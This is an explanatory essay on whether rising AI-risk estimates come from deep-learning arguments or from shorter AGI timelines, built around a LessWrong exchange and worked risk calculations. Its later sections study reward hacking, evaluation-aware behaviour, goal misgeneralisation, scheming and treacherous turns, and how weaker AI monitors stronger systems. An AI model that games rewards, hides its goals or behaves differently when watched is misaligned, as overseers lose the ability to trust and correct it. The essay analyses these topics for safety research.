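# Why estimates of AI risk change: arguments about deep learning or beliefs about when AGI will arrive

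## The question and the exchange that posed it

P(doom) is an informal term for a person's probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Many researchers, forecasters and commentators now give a higher figure than they once did, and they disagree about why. Some say that thinking about how today's AI systems work persuaded people that more advanced ones would be dangerous. Others say those people already thought so and now expect advanced AI sooner. A reassuring discovery about how AI systems learn ought to lower an estimate based on technical reasoning, but it would do much less to lower one that rose because advanced AI looks close. Someone with the second kind of estimate would be more reassured by a slowdown in progress.

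### The basic terms

A P(doom) figure means little unless the person giving it says which event it covers and by when. Some people count only the death of every human, while others include a permanent loss of human control over the future. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has put the chance that intelligent life goes totally extinct this century at around 1%. That 1% might not include a world in which machines had replaced every human, since a form of intelligence would survive, so the same person could consistently give a much higher P(doom). People who quote a P(doom) in conversation also often leave out the deadline, which is the date by which the catastrophe would have to happen, such as 2100.

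Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all human intellectual work. Barnett, among others, finds the term too vague and would often replace it with a more precise one. Two people who picture different systems can give different dates for AGI even if they agree about the pace of progress. A person's timelines are their probabilities for when AGI will arrive, often summarised as the year by which they give it a 50% chance.

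Deep learning is the method behind today's leading AI systems. Developers start with a large neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. They then run a training procedure that gradually changes the parameters so that the network scores better at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Because nobody writes the system's behaviour line by line, there is much room for disagreement about what behaviour training has produced.

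The last distinction is between conditional risk and overall risk. Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that someone builds AGI. Overall risk is the probability of catastrophe by a stated date, which takes into account the chance that nobody has built AGI by then. Suppose a man thinks he has a 2% chance of injury if he goes skiing this winter, and is as likely to go as to stay home. His overall risk of a skiing injury this winter is 1%. If a friend books the trip, that 1% becomes 2%, although the man has learned nothing new about skiing. A report of ice on the slopes would instead raise the conditional risk, the 2% he started with.

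### George Eliot's chapter

The two accounts came into direct conflict in May 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed AI risk. The exchange followed a post by David Gross (2025), *AI Doomerism in 1879*, which reproduced "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter from George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*. Gross remarked on how well the chapter anticipated modern fears about AI. Helen Small (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a scholarly article on the chapter, calls the book Eliot's "last and strangest work" and finds the chapter very peculiar even by that book's standards.

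Theophrastus, the narrator, watches a machine at the Bank of England weigh gold coins and sort the good from the bad, and he wonders where such inventions lead. He has also heard of a machine for drawing the right conclusion, and he expects inventors to improve it into an automaton for finding true premises. His friend Trost is unworried because he sees machines as extensions of the human body, which people must build, feed and interpret: "When we cease, they cease." Theophrastus replies that if machines need less tending as they improve, as Trost also believes, they may eventually supply, repair and reproduce themselves, whether by human design or as an unforeseen result. Natural selection would then lead machines to displace humans, who would put up little resistance because, with nothing left to do, they would already have degenerated.

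Eliot anticipated the modern conclusion better than the modern arguments for it. Her machines displace humanity by outcompeting it, without hostility or consciousness, whereas much of the present-day case concerns the goals that a very capable AI would pursue. Theophrastus also gives no probability, and his timeline isn't short, since the thinker he imagines foreseeing all this "can see his way through a thousand years or so". When Trost angrily asks whose premises these are, Theophrastus replies that nobody really holds them. Small reads the chapter as Eliot displaying her own literary technique to examine how hard it is to imagine the future. The chapter is therefore decent evidence that someone could describe a route to human displacement in 1879, but not that anyone then thought the route likely or near.

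### Barnett's argument and Baker's reply

In a comment on *AI Doomerism in 1879*, Barnett argued that if Eliot could state the core worry about AI before anybody knew anything about machine learning, the worry cannot depend deeply on the details of machine learning. Yet many people who think doom is likely defend their view with such details. He mentioned the counting argument for scheming, which is roughly the claim that training could easily produce an AI that only feigns good behaviour, because so many different hidden goals would lead it to do so. If such arguments did not produce the belief, he thought it was a mistake to debate them as though they were cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger question.

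He narrowed the claim as the thread went on. He used "belief in doom" to mean the belief that doom is more likely than not, and he allowed that technical arguments could be relevant without being decisive for most believers.

One commenter doubted that the main arguments for doom are even presented as resting on deep learning. Barnett replied by citing the announcement of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about advanced AI for many years. They wrote that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. Barnett took the wording as a sign that deep learning is the main source of their confidence, and he proposed a test. If abstract reasoning of the nineteenth-century kind would have led someone to put the chance of doom at 5%, and seeing modern deep learning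 then raised it to 95%, deep learning is that person's primary source of concern. If the abstract reasoning alone would have led them to 95%, their concern is not about deep learning at all.

The book announcement is weak evidence for this. As another participant objected, a publicity text does not record how its authors came to believe what they believe. The sentence is also conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares say what they expect to happen if someone builds the thing, but not when that might be.

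Garrett Baker replied that Yudkowsky had argued these points long before deep learning. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky had long warned of a significant risk but, unless he was mistaken, had begun to argue mainly for a high probability only around the time deep learning emerged. Baker then distinguished P(doom) from the probability of doom given that AGI arrives soon, and wrote that a person can have quite different reasons for each. General reasoning can make the conditional probability high, while P(doom) stays low as long as AGI seems far off. Baker argued that deep learning has mainly raised the probability that AGI comes soon, and that the technical considerations involved amount to extrapolating AI systems' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. He added that most people are worried mainly because AGI seems to be approaching quickly.

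Baker supported the claim about general reasoning with a quick search of Arbital, a website that holds much of the older writing on AI risk. "Deep learning" returned two results, while "utility function", a numerical ranking of outcomes that an agent tries to maximize, returned five pages of results. The count fits his view of where the arguments began, but it is limited evidence. Most of Arbital's articles date from the mid-2010s, so they don't show what has persuaded people since, and the frequency of a phrase is a crude guide to what an argument depends on.

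Barnett did not accept Baker's appeal to timelines. He wrote that expecting AGI soon does not by itself justify a high probability of doom. Someone could reasonably have believed all along that AGI would come eventually, and that person should not raise their P(doom) merely because time is passing. When people say that short timelines drive their estimate, they probably mean that AGI now looks set to arrive through deep learning, which they consider riskier than whatever a slower and more deliberate effort would have produced. In that case, he said, the timelines reply supports his own point.

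Whether Barnett is right depends on the deadline for P(doom), which neither man stated. If someone was always certain that AGI would come, and their P(doom) has no deadline, expecting AGI sooner changes their estimate only if it also changes how dangerous they think AGI would be, so Barnett's answer holds for them. It fails for someone whose estimate runs to 2100 and who used to think AGI would probably come later than that, or never. Baker was also describing a response to new evidence about the pace of progress, not to the mere passing of time.

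The condition in Baker's formula was "AGI soon", and the risk given AGI soon may differ from the risk given AGI at some point. AGI in five years would leave less time to prepare than AGI in fifty, and it would probably come from methods close to present ones. News about when AGI will arrive can therefore change the conditional risk as well, and Barnett's remark about riskier methods describes one way this could happen.

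### Other replies in the thread

Some participants rejected Barnett's starting point. One compared it to saying that, because Leonardo da Vinci tried to design a flying machine without understanding aerodynamics, the Wright brothers' confidence in their aeroplane could not have rested on aerodynamics either. This commenter, who gave the most developed reply, thought everyone should start with a prior, a probability held before looking at the detailed evidence, and then adjust it using facts about machine learning. In the commenter's view, general arguments of the kind available in the nineteenth century could reasonably bring someone's estimate above 5%, but not above 50% and certainly not above 90%, and technical facts could then move it to either side of 50%.

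Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had made the commenter somewhat more optimistic about safety. The turn towards training AI by reward on long tasks had made the commenter somewhat more worried. The net effect was small, leaving the commenter's own estimate moderately lower than it would have been without looking at any AI systems. This is only one person, but the case shows that deep-learning arguments can matter a good deal to someone's reasoning and still leave the final number roughly where it was.

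The same commenter turned Barnett's argument around. People in the nineteenth century surely also said that machines are tools and that tools always serve their makers, and Trost says almost exactly this in Eliot's chapter. By Barnett's reasoning, anyone who now thinks AI is safe on technical grounds must really be relying on that old intuition. If Theophrastus's speech counts against the sincerity of technical arguments for doom, Trost's counts equally against technical arguments for safety. The speeches show that either belief could rest on an intuition, but not that it does.

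Another participant took the opposite view, saying that no technical fact about current systems had moved their overall view more than the simple thought that building minds vastly smarter than our own seems dangerous. They saw little reason why such facts should. Details of today's AI seemed to them about as useful for predicting whether a far more intelligent system would care about humans as details of beetle neurons are for predicting whether a government will care about its citizens. The neurons have some relevance, but they are the wrong level to look at. The participant also wrote that someone who hears a flood is coming wants to know the direction of the water and the shape of the land, and doesn't need the hydrodynamics.

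The beetle comparison seems weaker the sooner one expects AGI. A system built within a few years by scaling up present methods would resemble present systems much more than a government resembles a beetle, so a person with short timelines has more reason to care about how current networks behave.

A third commenter called the danger a matter of common sense, like drinking from a bottle marked poison without knowing how the poison works. They also complained of a double standard, since no technical understanding of deep learning predicts that the companies' final products will be safe. Barnett replied that this conceded his point. He argued that if common sense produces the belief, people should discuss common sense and stop treating technical disputes as the real disagreement. He was probably right about these two commenters, but their intuition may not be the one he had in mind, which concerned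 artificial minds as such. One participant observed that biological aliens of superior intelligence would be dangerous for broadly similar reasons. Someone who fears such aliens as much as the machines is reacting to intelligence.

That participant also read Yudkowsky and Soares as needing both kinds of argument. On this reading, they think AI can go well only if someone has a detailed theory of how to put human values into a form that a machine can optimise. That requirement comes from general reasoning that predates deep learning, but they expect developers to fail to meet it because deep learning is on track to deliver superhuman optimisation without the theory.

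### What the participants ran together

Much of the friction, as Barnett himself said, came from the difference between possible and probable doom. He did not dispute that advanced AI might be dangerous, but he wanted to know why people go further and think catastrophe is more likely than not. Several replies defended an estimate of a few per cent or a general sense of danger, neither of which he had disputed.

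The reasons for an estimate's level can also differ from the reasons it changed. If someone has always put conditional risk at 80%, and their probability of AGI by 2100 rises from 10% to 50%, their estimate of overall risk by 2100 rises from 8% to 40% (counting only catastrophes that follow from AGI, and assuming they happen by then). General arguments fixed the 80%, and the whole rise came from timelines. By Barnett's test, deep learning would still be the primary source of this person's concern, because most of the 40% appeared after they saw what deep learning could do. The test shows that deep learning moved the estimate, but not whether it did so through conditional risk or through timelines, which was the point Barnett and Baker disputed.

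Barnett and Baker were also explaining different things. Barnett was discussing why some people believe in doom and others don't, while Baker was explaining why the same people became more worried. Technical arguments could matter greatly to the disagreement even if they had almost no effect on how worried each person became over time. In *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, an alignment researcher (someone who works on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) puts the chance of doom at around 5% and rejects Yudkowsky's specific arguments, partly because the researcher thinks that human values form by principles not very different from those of deep learning. That helps explain why the two disagree so much, but not whether either had recently changed his mind.

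Barnett's phrase "most AI doomers" is itself a problem, because it implies that they share a reason for their rising estimates. Six months later, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay answering critics of their company, that there is no standard argument to respond to and no single text that unites the people worried about AI. If so, the explanation may well differ from one person to the next.

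### The competing explanations

The technical explanation is that risk estimates changed because deep-learning arguments changed people's conditional risk. These arguments, which can raise or lower an estimate, are based on how neural networks are trained and what they learn. Barnett's suggestion that short timelines worry people because they imply a riskier method falls under this explanation, even though the worry appears to be about dates.

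According to the timelines explanation, risk estimates changed because people came to expect AGI sooner. In the pure version of this explanation, estimates of conditional risk do not change, because they rest on general arguments, which do not depend on how the AI is built. Deep learning still matters as the reason people expect AGI early.

Barnett's third candidate was a general intuition about artificial minds. He proposed that the arguments for doom may come from a philosophical view that biological life is good by default and artificial life is bad or dangerous by default, perhaps because it lacks consciousness or seems cold and calculating. This intuition could explain why some estimates are high, but it is harder to use it to explain why they rose. Eliot put it into print in 1879, so something recent would have had to strengthen it.

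## How an earlier arrival date changes a risk estimate

An estimate of overall risk is a sum over the years in which AGI might arrive. For each year before the deadline, multiply the probability that AGI first arrives in that year by the conditional risk for an AGI that arrives then, and add up the results:

R = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

Here p₁ is the probability that AGI arrives in the first year, c₁ is the conditional risk if it does, and year n is the last year before the deadline. For a P(doom) with no deadline, the sum covers all future years. The formula leaves out catastrophes caused by AI systems that fall short of AGI.

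Strictly, each c should count only catastrophes that happen before the deadline. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034. It also gives a 50% chance that, within ten years of such AI arriving, humans would lose any plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. On those numbers, AGI in 2034 could easily cause a catastrophe by 2050 but not by 2040. To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples below assume that any catastrophe follows soon after AGI.

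Expecting AGI earlier can raise the total risk estimate in three ways. AGI becomes more likely to arrive before the deadline, less time remains to prepare, and an early AGI would probably be built by existing companies with existing methods. The first effect raises the total through the arrival probabilities alone. The other two matter only if they make the conditional risk higher for early years than for late ones.

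### More arrivals before the deadline

Suppose a woman puts conditional risk at 20%, whatever year AGI arrives. If news about AI progress raises her probability of AGI by 2100 from 70% to 95%, her overall risk by 2100 rises from 14% to 19%. If the same news raises her probability of AGI by 2035 from 10% to 60%, her overall risk by 2035 rises from 2% to 12%. Her estimate for 2100 has grown by about a third and her estimate for 2035 has grown sixfold, although her view of how dangerous AGI would be has not changed.

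The difference depends on how much each arrival probability could still rise. If conditional risk stays fixed, a change in timelines can multiply a risk estimate by at most one divided by the old probability of arrival. Her 14% estimate could therefore not have risen above 20%, while her 2% estimate could have risen tenfold. Timelines can explain a large rise in an estimate with a near deadline, but they explain much less of a large rise in a no-deadline estimate from someone who always expected AGI. Barnett's reply to Baker holds in this second case.

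Some published models separate arrival from danger in this way. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four factors. The first, p₁, is the probability that transformative AI, meaning machines better than humans at every economically valuable task, emerges within a set period. The others are the probability that it takes over the main decisions in society (p₂), that its goals are then misaligned with human flourishing (p₃), and that an AI with good goals at the outset cannot correct them if they later prove harmful (p₄). In their notation:

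p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Everything that multiplies p₁ is conditional risk, so the formula is the same as p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃)p₄].

Very different beliefs can give nearly the same total. If all four factors are 50%, P(doom) is about 19%. If arrival is certain, takeover and misalignment each have a probability of 30%, and p₄ is 50%, it is about 20%. Becoming certain that transformative AI will arrive within the period would raise the first total to 37.5% but leave the second unchanged, because the second already assumes certain arrival. Growiec and Prettner match sets of factors like these to the published totals of well-known people, but Growiec and Prettner chose the factors themselves as illustrations, and those people have not stated them.

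The model uses the same p₂, p₃ and p₄ no matter when the AI arrives, so it cannot show the effect of having less time to prepare. Growiec and Prettner list short timelines among the reasons alignment is hard, but a user of their formula would have to raise p₃ to account for this.

*Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk* objects that the way the report under review breaks P(doom) into factors may bias readers towards low estimates, because it focuses on how humanity might avoid a catastrophe and not on how it might reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. If the objection is right, it affects the level of an estimate more than its proportional response to timelines, because doubling the conditional risk doubles the estimate both before and after a change in timelines.

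### When the risk depends on the date

Suppose someone thinks conditional risk is 40% if AGI arrives before 2040 and 10% if it arrives between 2040 and 2100. They start with a 20% chance of arrival in the early period and 50% in the late one, so their overall risk is 8% plus 5%, or 13%. They then come to expect AGI much sooner and change the arrival probabilities to 70% and 25%. Their overall risk becomes 28% plus 2.5%, or 30.5%.

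His probability of AGI by 2100 has gone from 70% to 95%, exactly as the woman's did, but his risk estimate has risen by 17.5 points and hers by only 5. He has not changed his mind about how dangerous AGI would be if it arrived in any particular year. But his probability of catastrophe given AGI by 2100, with no year specified, has gone from about 19% to about 32%. It rose because more of the arrivals he imagines are now early ones, though the rise can look like a change of view about AGI.

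Someone with these conditional risks could also sharply raise an estimate that has no deadline. If they had always been certain that AGI would arrive eventually, but raised their probability of it arriving before 2040 from 20% to 70%, their P(doom) would rise from 16% to 31%. How much of such a change timelines can explain therefore depends on how steeply the person thinks the risk falls if AGI arrives later.

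Two sources from 2022 give a rough idea of the range. elifland (2022) found no earlier survey that asked how AI risk varies with timelines, and so gave personal forecasts and invited others to add theirs in *Forecasting thread*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Metaculus, a forecasting website, then hosted the question as *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022).

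| When AGI arrives | Chance of arrival, elifland | Conditional risk, elifland | Conditional risk, Metaculus median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 50% |
| 2025–2029 | 8% | 60% | 50% |
| 2030–2039 | 28% | 55% | 28% |
| 2040–2059 | 25% | 50% | 16% |
| 2060 or later | 38% | 45% | 15% (to 2099) |

The products in elifland's forecast add up to just over 50%. Suppose elifland had later moved to a 50% chance of AGI in 2025–2029, 30% in the 2030s and 10% in each of the two later periods, but kept the same conditional risks. The part of the estimate that comes from AGI before 2030 would have risen from about 5% to 30%, but the total with no deadline would have risen only from about 50% to 56%. With the Metaculus medians in place of elifland's conditional risks, the same change in timelines would raise the total from about 22% to 36.5%.

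Neither set of numbers deserves much weight as a forecast. The thread did not define AGI, and a commenter had to ask what elifland meant by it. The Metaculus question closes in 2125, and no one would be alive to receive points for correctly predicting human extinction. The numbers do show that people who agree that early AGI is more dangerous can disagree greatly about how much more.

### Dividing a rise between timelines and conditional risk

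Many people will have changed both numbers. Suppose someone's probability of AGI by 2100 rises from 70% to 95% while their conditional risk rises from 10% to 30%. Their overall risk then rises by 21.5 points, from 7% to 28.5%. How much of that is due to timelines depends on which number changed first. The change in timelines added 2.5 points (25% of 10%) if it came first, but 7.5 points (25% of 30%) if conditional risk had already reached 30%.

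A reasonable compromise is to hold each factor at its average while the other changes. The average conditional risk is 20%, so the 25-point change in the probability of AGI, due to timelines, accounts for 5 points (25% of 20%). The average probability of AGI is 82.5%, so the 20-point change in conditional risk accounts for 16.5 points (20% of 82.5%). Together they make up the full 21.5-point change.

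The change in timelines alone would have added 2.5 points, and the change in conditional risk alone would have added 14. The other 5 points exist only because both went up. Using averages divides those 5 points equally between the two factors, but other divisions would also fit the numbers. The method also assumes that the person had the same event and deadline in mind both times, and that either factor could have changed without the other. If a person raised their conditional risk because AGI now seemed close, the calculation still attributes the effect of that increase to conditional risk. The split therefore can't by itself establish why the person changed their mind.

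If conditional risk depends on when AGI arrives, the calculation has to be done separately for each period. The man's conditional risk for each period never changed, so the entire 17.5-point change in his estimate came from timelines. Calculating separately for the years before and after 2040 gives this result, while the simple version, which uses his averages of 19% and 32%, wrongly attributes about 11 of those points to conditional risk.

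### Whether less time means more danger

The most obvious reason to think early AGI would be more dangerous is that it leaves less time for safety research. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates this effect for superintelligent AI, meaning AI much smarter than the best humans in practically every field. It assumes a 50% chance of existential catastrophe if such a system had arrived in 2022, and that this risk falls by about one percentage point a year as research accumulates. At that rate, the risk would be 42% for an arrival in 2030 and 12% for one in 2060.

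The straight line is a guess about how several effects combine. Progress might slow once researchers have solved the easier problems, but might speed up as the field grows and as it becomes clearer which kind of AI the research has to work on. The starting figure is also a guess, chosen because only a little safety work had been done. According to the source, the estimates are very uncertain and meant only to be the right order of magnitude.

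*The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) considers a plan that would prevent AGI from destroying the world once it was in place. Completing the plan n years sooner reduces the risk by roughly n times the yearly probability of catastrophe around that time. The post estimates this reduction at a third to half a percentage point per year, so finishing five years sooner would cut the risk by about two points. Likewise, if AGI moves five years closer and the plan does not, the risk rises by a similar amount. For someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% a year over the coming decade, the increase would be about 25 points. The rule assumes that the plan's progress is independent of when AGI arrives. That may be too pessimistic, since people would probably work harder on the plan if they saw AGI coming.

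Time is also only useful if somebody uses it well. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this by separating two dangers. State hazard is the danger from each month of operating a given AI system, and step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger one. In the model, the rate of catastrophe at any moment is:

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

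where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower progress spreads the same steps over more months, so the total step hazard stays the same while the state hazard accumulates for longer. Without any growth in S, delay makes things slightly worse.

Gan then fits the model to two judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if companies go at full speed for the 18 months between AI that can automate software engineering and AI that outclasses top experts at almost every mental task. It puts the chance at 40% under a system of government risk limits, which Gan represents as a year's pause at the start. For both estimates to be right, each month of safety research at the usual level of effort must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. A total hazard of H over the period corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 −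 e^(−H). The year of research cuts H from 1.39 to 0.49, while the waiting adds only about 0.02.

This calculation can't confirm that a year's delay would help so much, because Gan chose the productivity of research to reproduce the 40%. If the research were half as productive, the same equation would give a risk of about 57%, and if it were useless, about 76%. Gan's extra year also comes at a valuable time, when AI systems already resemble the dangerous ones but are still fairly weak. An extra year before any systems resembled the dangerous ones might reduce the risk less.

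elifland has a related doubt. Longer timelines probably help if alignment takes hard technical work, but under some assumptions they could leave less time with the strong systems that researchers most need to study. In *My AI Opinions*, P(doom) differs by 20 percentage points between a very good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work and a mediocre team that its company rushes along. That comparison combines time with skill and resources, so time alone presumably accounts for less than 20 points.

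### What kind of AGI would come early

These models mostly estimate what would happen if people delayed AGI. A person who revises their timelines faces a slightly different question, because evidence that AGI is close is also evidence about other facts that affect the risk, such as how easy AGI is to build. If it is easy to build, it may also be easy to improve, and the danger could then be high for reasons that a deliberate delay would not remove.

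Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, makes this argument by comparing three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It expects capabilities to rise faster after an early date, because AI can improve itself most quickly through better software and will probably automate software research before chip design and manufacture. A fast rise is dangerous partly because many safety plans rely on weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones, and these plans work less well if the gap between the two grows quickly. Later dates would also bring more safety funding and eight to eighteen more years of general scientific progress.

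The strongest argument in the same note that early arrival reduces the risk is that an AGI built soon is more likely to be trained by the present method. Developers now train systems first on human writing, which gives the systems a good understanding of human values and may make it relatively easy to train them to act on those values. A system trained from scratch to win strategy games might be much harder to make safe. Forethought still concludes that AI takeover is probably less likely on longer timelines. Someone who found the argument about human writing very persuasive could reasonably conclude the opposite, but that conclusion would rest on a claim about deep learning, which makes the timelines and technical explanations hard to separate here.

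The stock of computing power could also raise or lower the risk estimate. A late arrival could create a hardware overhang, in which there is more computing power than existing AI software can use well. If somebody then finds the missing software, AI could improve very abruptly. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* lists an overhang among the things that could increase AI risk. Whether one develops seems to depend on why AGI is late. If an idea is missing, unused chips would accumulate, but if AGI needs far more chips, there would be no unused stock when it arrives and progress afterwards may well be slower.

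More computing power also helps safety research if developers use it for that. In Gan's scenario, the amount available quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late would need only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to follow its original schedule. It could use the rest for safety research or to go faster.

The effect of the number of competitors is even harder to assess. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that the winner of a race may be whoever skipped the work of making the system safe, since that work takes time. A later date gives more companies and countries a chance to join. Forethought expects a leading American company to build AGI first if it arrives by 2027, but gives China and the United States about equal chances by 2045, and it thinks the people now working on AI safety would have less influence by then. But a later date also gives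 governments more time to negotiate limits. elifland was unsure which effect would be larger, but thought longer timelines were slightly better because they probably come with more warning shots, smaller AI disasters that alarm people into acting.

Even a few competitors may feel pressure to race. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would leave little room for caution even if AGI came soon. The number of competitors probably matters less than whether the leaders can slow down without losing their lead, and that may not be any easier in 2045.

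Some arguments for wanting AGI sooner don't affect P(doom). *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who must weigh a dangerous operation now against a daily risk that adds up if they wait. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* notes that a safe superintelligence could protect people from other threats, especially future technologies such as engineered pathogens. By its figures, delay reduces total existential risk if these other threats add less than about one percentage point a year. These arguments concern catastrophes that AI would prevent, so a person could accept all of them and still give a higher P(doom) for an early arrival than for a late one.

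## What arguments about deep learning do to a risk estimate

The technical explanation is right only if arguments about neural networks changed people's conditional risk. We can test what these arguments add to the older, general ones by asking whether each would still hold if developers built AGI another way, such as by writing its rules and goals by hand.

### The general arguments

The older case rests mainly on two claims. The first is that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. A highly capable system could aim at almost anything, so greater ability would not by itself make it care about people. The second is that gaining power helps with most goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) traces this claim to a 2012 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that some intermediate aims help with almost any final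 goal. These include acquiring resources, influencing others, stopping anyone from changing one's goals, and staying in existence, since a system that no longer exists cannot pursue its goals.

Turner and colleagues stated the claim about power mathematically in 2021. Ngo and colleagues summarise their definition of a situation's power as its average value across a wide range of possible goals. Being switched off would give an agent low power, because it could then do little towards most goals. Turner's team proved that in many kinds of environment, the best strategy for a randomly chosen goal tends to lead to situations with high power. However, developers don't choose goals at random, so the theorem can't show which goals a real system would have.

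Both claims apply to any sufficiently capable AI, including one that programmers wrote line by line. They are a reason to worry, but they don't help much in estimating the risk, because they leave open how often developers would end up with an AI that has a harmful goal and whether anyone would notice in time. Deep-learning arguments are meant to help answer those questions. Ngo and colleagues wrote their paper partly because most earlier work used abstract concepts from older AI research, and it was unclear whether the conclusions applied to neural networks.

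They assume that developers first train one large network to predict data such as text, then improve it through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives numerical rewards, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high rewards. Here the reward comes from a model trained to predict which outputs people will approve of.

### Rewarding what looks good

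Training scores a system's behavior without measuring the reasons for it. Work that only looks good to the scorer therefore earns the same reward as good work. In one experiment that Ngo and colleagues describe, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The system instead learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera, where it appeared to be holding the ball, and the human supervisors rewarded it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is set up.

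Reward hacking becomes harder to prevent as tasks get longer and their results get harder to check. A system rewarded for making money on the stock market might learn to manipulate prices, and one rewarded for new scientific findings might learn to falsify data. Punishing the misconduct that supervisors catch can make the problem worse, because the system may learn which kinds they miss.

A system could misbehave undetected more easily if it knew what its supervisors look for and when they are looking. Ngo and colleagues call such knowledge situational awareness. They asked a March 2023 version of GPT-4 a set of questions about a model's own design and training, and it answered 85% correctly. In another test, GPT-4 correctly identified whether each news article could have been in its original training data. These results show that a model can have the relevant knowledge, but not that it would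 use it to misbehave.

The problem can also arise without neural networks. In 2001 Wilke and colleagues reported that digital organisms, which are small computer programs that reproduce and evolve, had evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them. The programs stopped their unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resumed it afterwards. Any method that searches for whatever scores well could produce something similar. A person who always expected AGI to come from such a search should therefore not raise their conditional risk much on learning that deep learning has this flaw. Someone who expected programmers to write the behaviour directly has more reason to raise theirs.

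### Learning a goal that only fits the training data

An agent trained with a flawless reward can still learn the wrong goal, because two goals can call for the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour afterwards. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a simple game to open boxes, each of which needed a key. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was always useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents kept collecting keys they had no boxes for. Researchers call this competent pursuit of the wrong goal "goal misgeneralisation".

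More capable systems could make the problem worse. Suppose an AI plans by using one internal model to predict the results of its actions and another to judge how good those results are. If its judgments are wrong, better predictions help it reach the wrong results more reliably.

Ngo and colleagues expect networks to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. If the people giving feedback often hold false beliefs, a network will get more reward for being convincing than for being truthful. If many tasks require resources, training may reinforce gathering resources as a goal in itself. A network might also come to value a high recorded reward, however it obtains it.

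These goals would probably threaten humanity only if they applied over long periods and in unfamiliar situations. Ngo and colleagues think networks will learn such broad goals because networks already generalise well. Their example is InstructGPT, an early language model that was trained to follow instructions in English and also followed them in French. This shows that a learned tendency can extend beyond its training, but the tendency was roughly the intended one, so the example is at least as good a reason for optimism as for worry.

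People often support the argument by comparing training to evolution, which gave humans a desire for social approval because approval once helped them have descendants. Yudkowsky and Soares use an evolutionary analogy to argue that present methods would give AI systems preferences very different from ours. Barnett and colleagues object that the two do not set out their premises clearly or offer a theory that data could prove false. This objection is weaker against the keys experiment, which anybody can repeat, although a result from a toy game may not carry over to AGI.

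The comparison with evolution also shows that the argument would apply to any system that learns its goals from a limited set of situations. It would not apply to a system with a handwritten goal, where the danger would be that the programmer had written the wrong one.

### The counting argument for scheming

A system with the wrong goal might hide it. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the word "schemer" for an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the older term "treacherous turn" for what could follow, when a system that appeared aligned in training reveals different priorities once it is in use and capable enough.

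To scheme, an AI must understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the current episode, and conclude that scoring well now is a good way to get power later. An episode is roughly the stretch of activity over which training scores the AI's behaviour.

The counting argument is about which goals would lead an AI to score highly in training. An AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal, close to whatever the training rewards. A schemer could want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because any of these goals would give it the same reason to behave well for now. So more of the goals that lead to a high score are schemers' goals. In what Carlsmith calls the strict version, this means training will probably produce a schemer unless there is some reason to think otherwise.

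Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the strict version of the counting argument. If Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, he may still eat Mexican food tonight because he likes it better. Similarly, training may be more likely to produce one kind of AI than another, however many goals each kind could have. Carlsmith relies more on a "hazy" version: there seem to be many ways training could produce a schemer, so without a good account of why it would avoid them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this argument is not especially principled.

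Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human AI that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and has gone through standard training on long, varied, real-world tasks. Several considerations keep the figure from being higher. Training would keep changing the AI's goals even while it schemed, and might lead it to value the tasks themselves. For scheming to work, a model too weak to escape human control would need its goals to survive into a later model that could escape. Scheming also takes extra reasoning, which could lower the AI's score. And before the AI understands its situation, training penalises any long-term goal that reduces its reward. He thinks developers could reduce the risk further by using shorter tasks, or by testing models more rigorously before they understand their situation.

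The 25% is the probability of scheming, which differs from P(doom) because a schemer might never get an opportunity, or might fail. Suppose a woman thinks that 40% of schemers would cause a catastrophe, and that other routes to catastrophe add five percentage points. With Carlsmith's figure, her conditional risk is 15%. If she lowered her probability of scheming to 0.1%, it would fall to about 5% without any change in her timelines.

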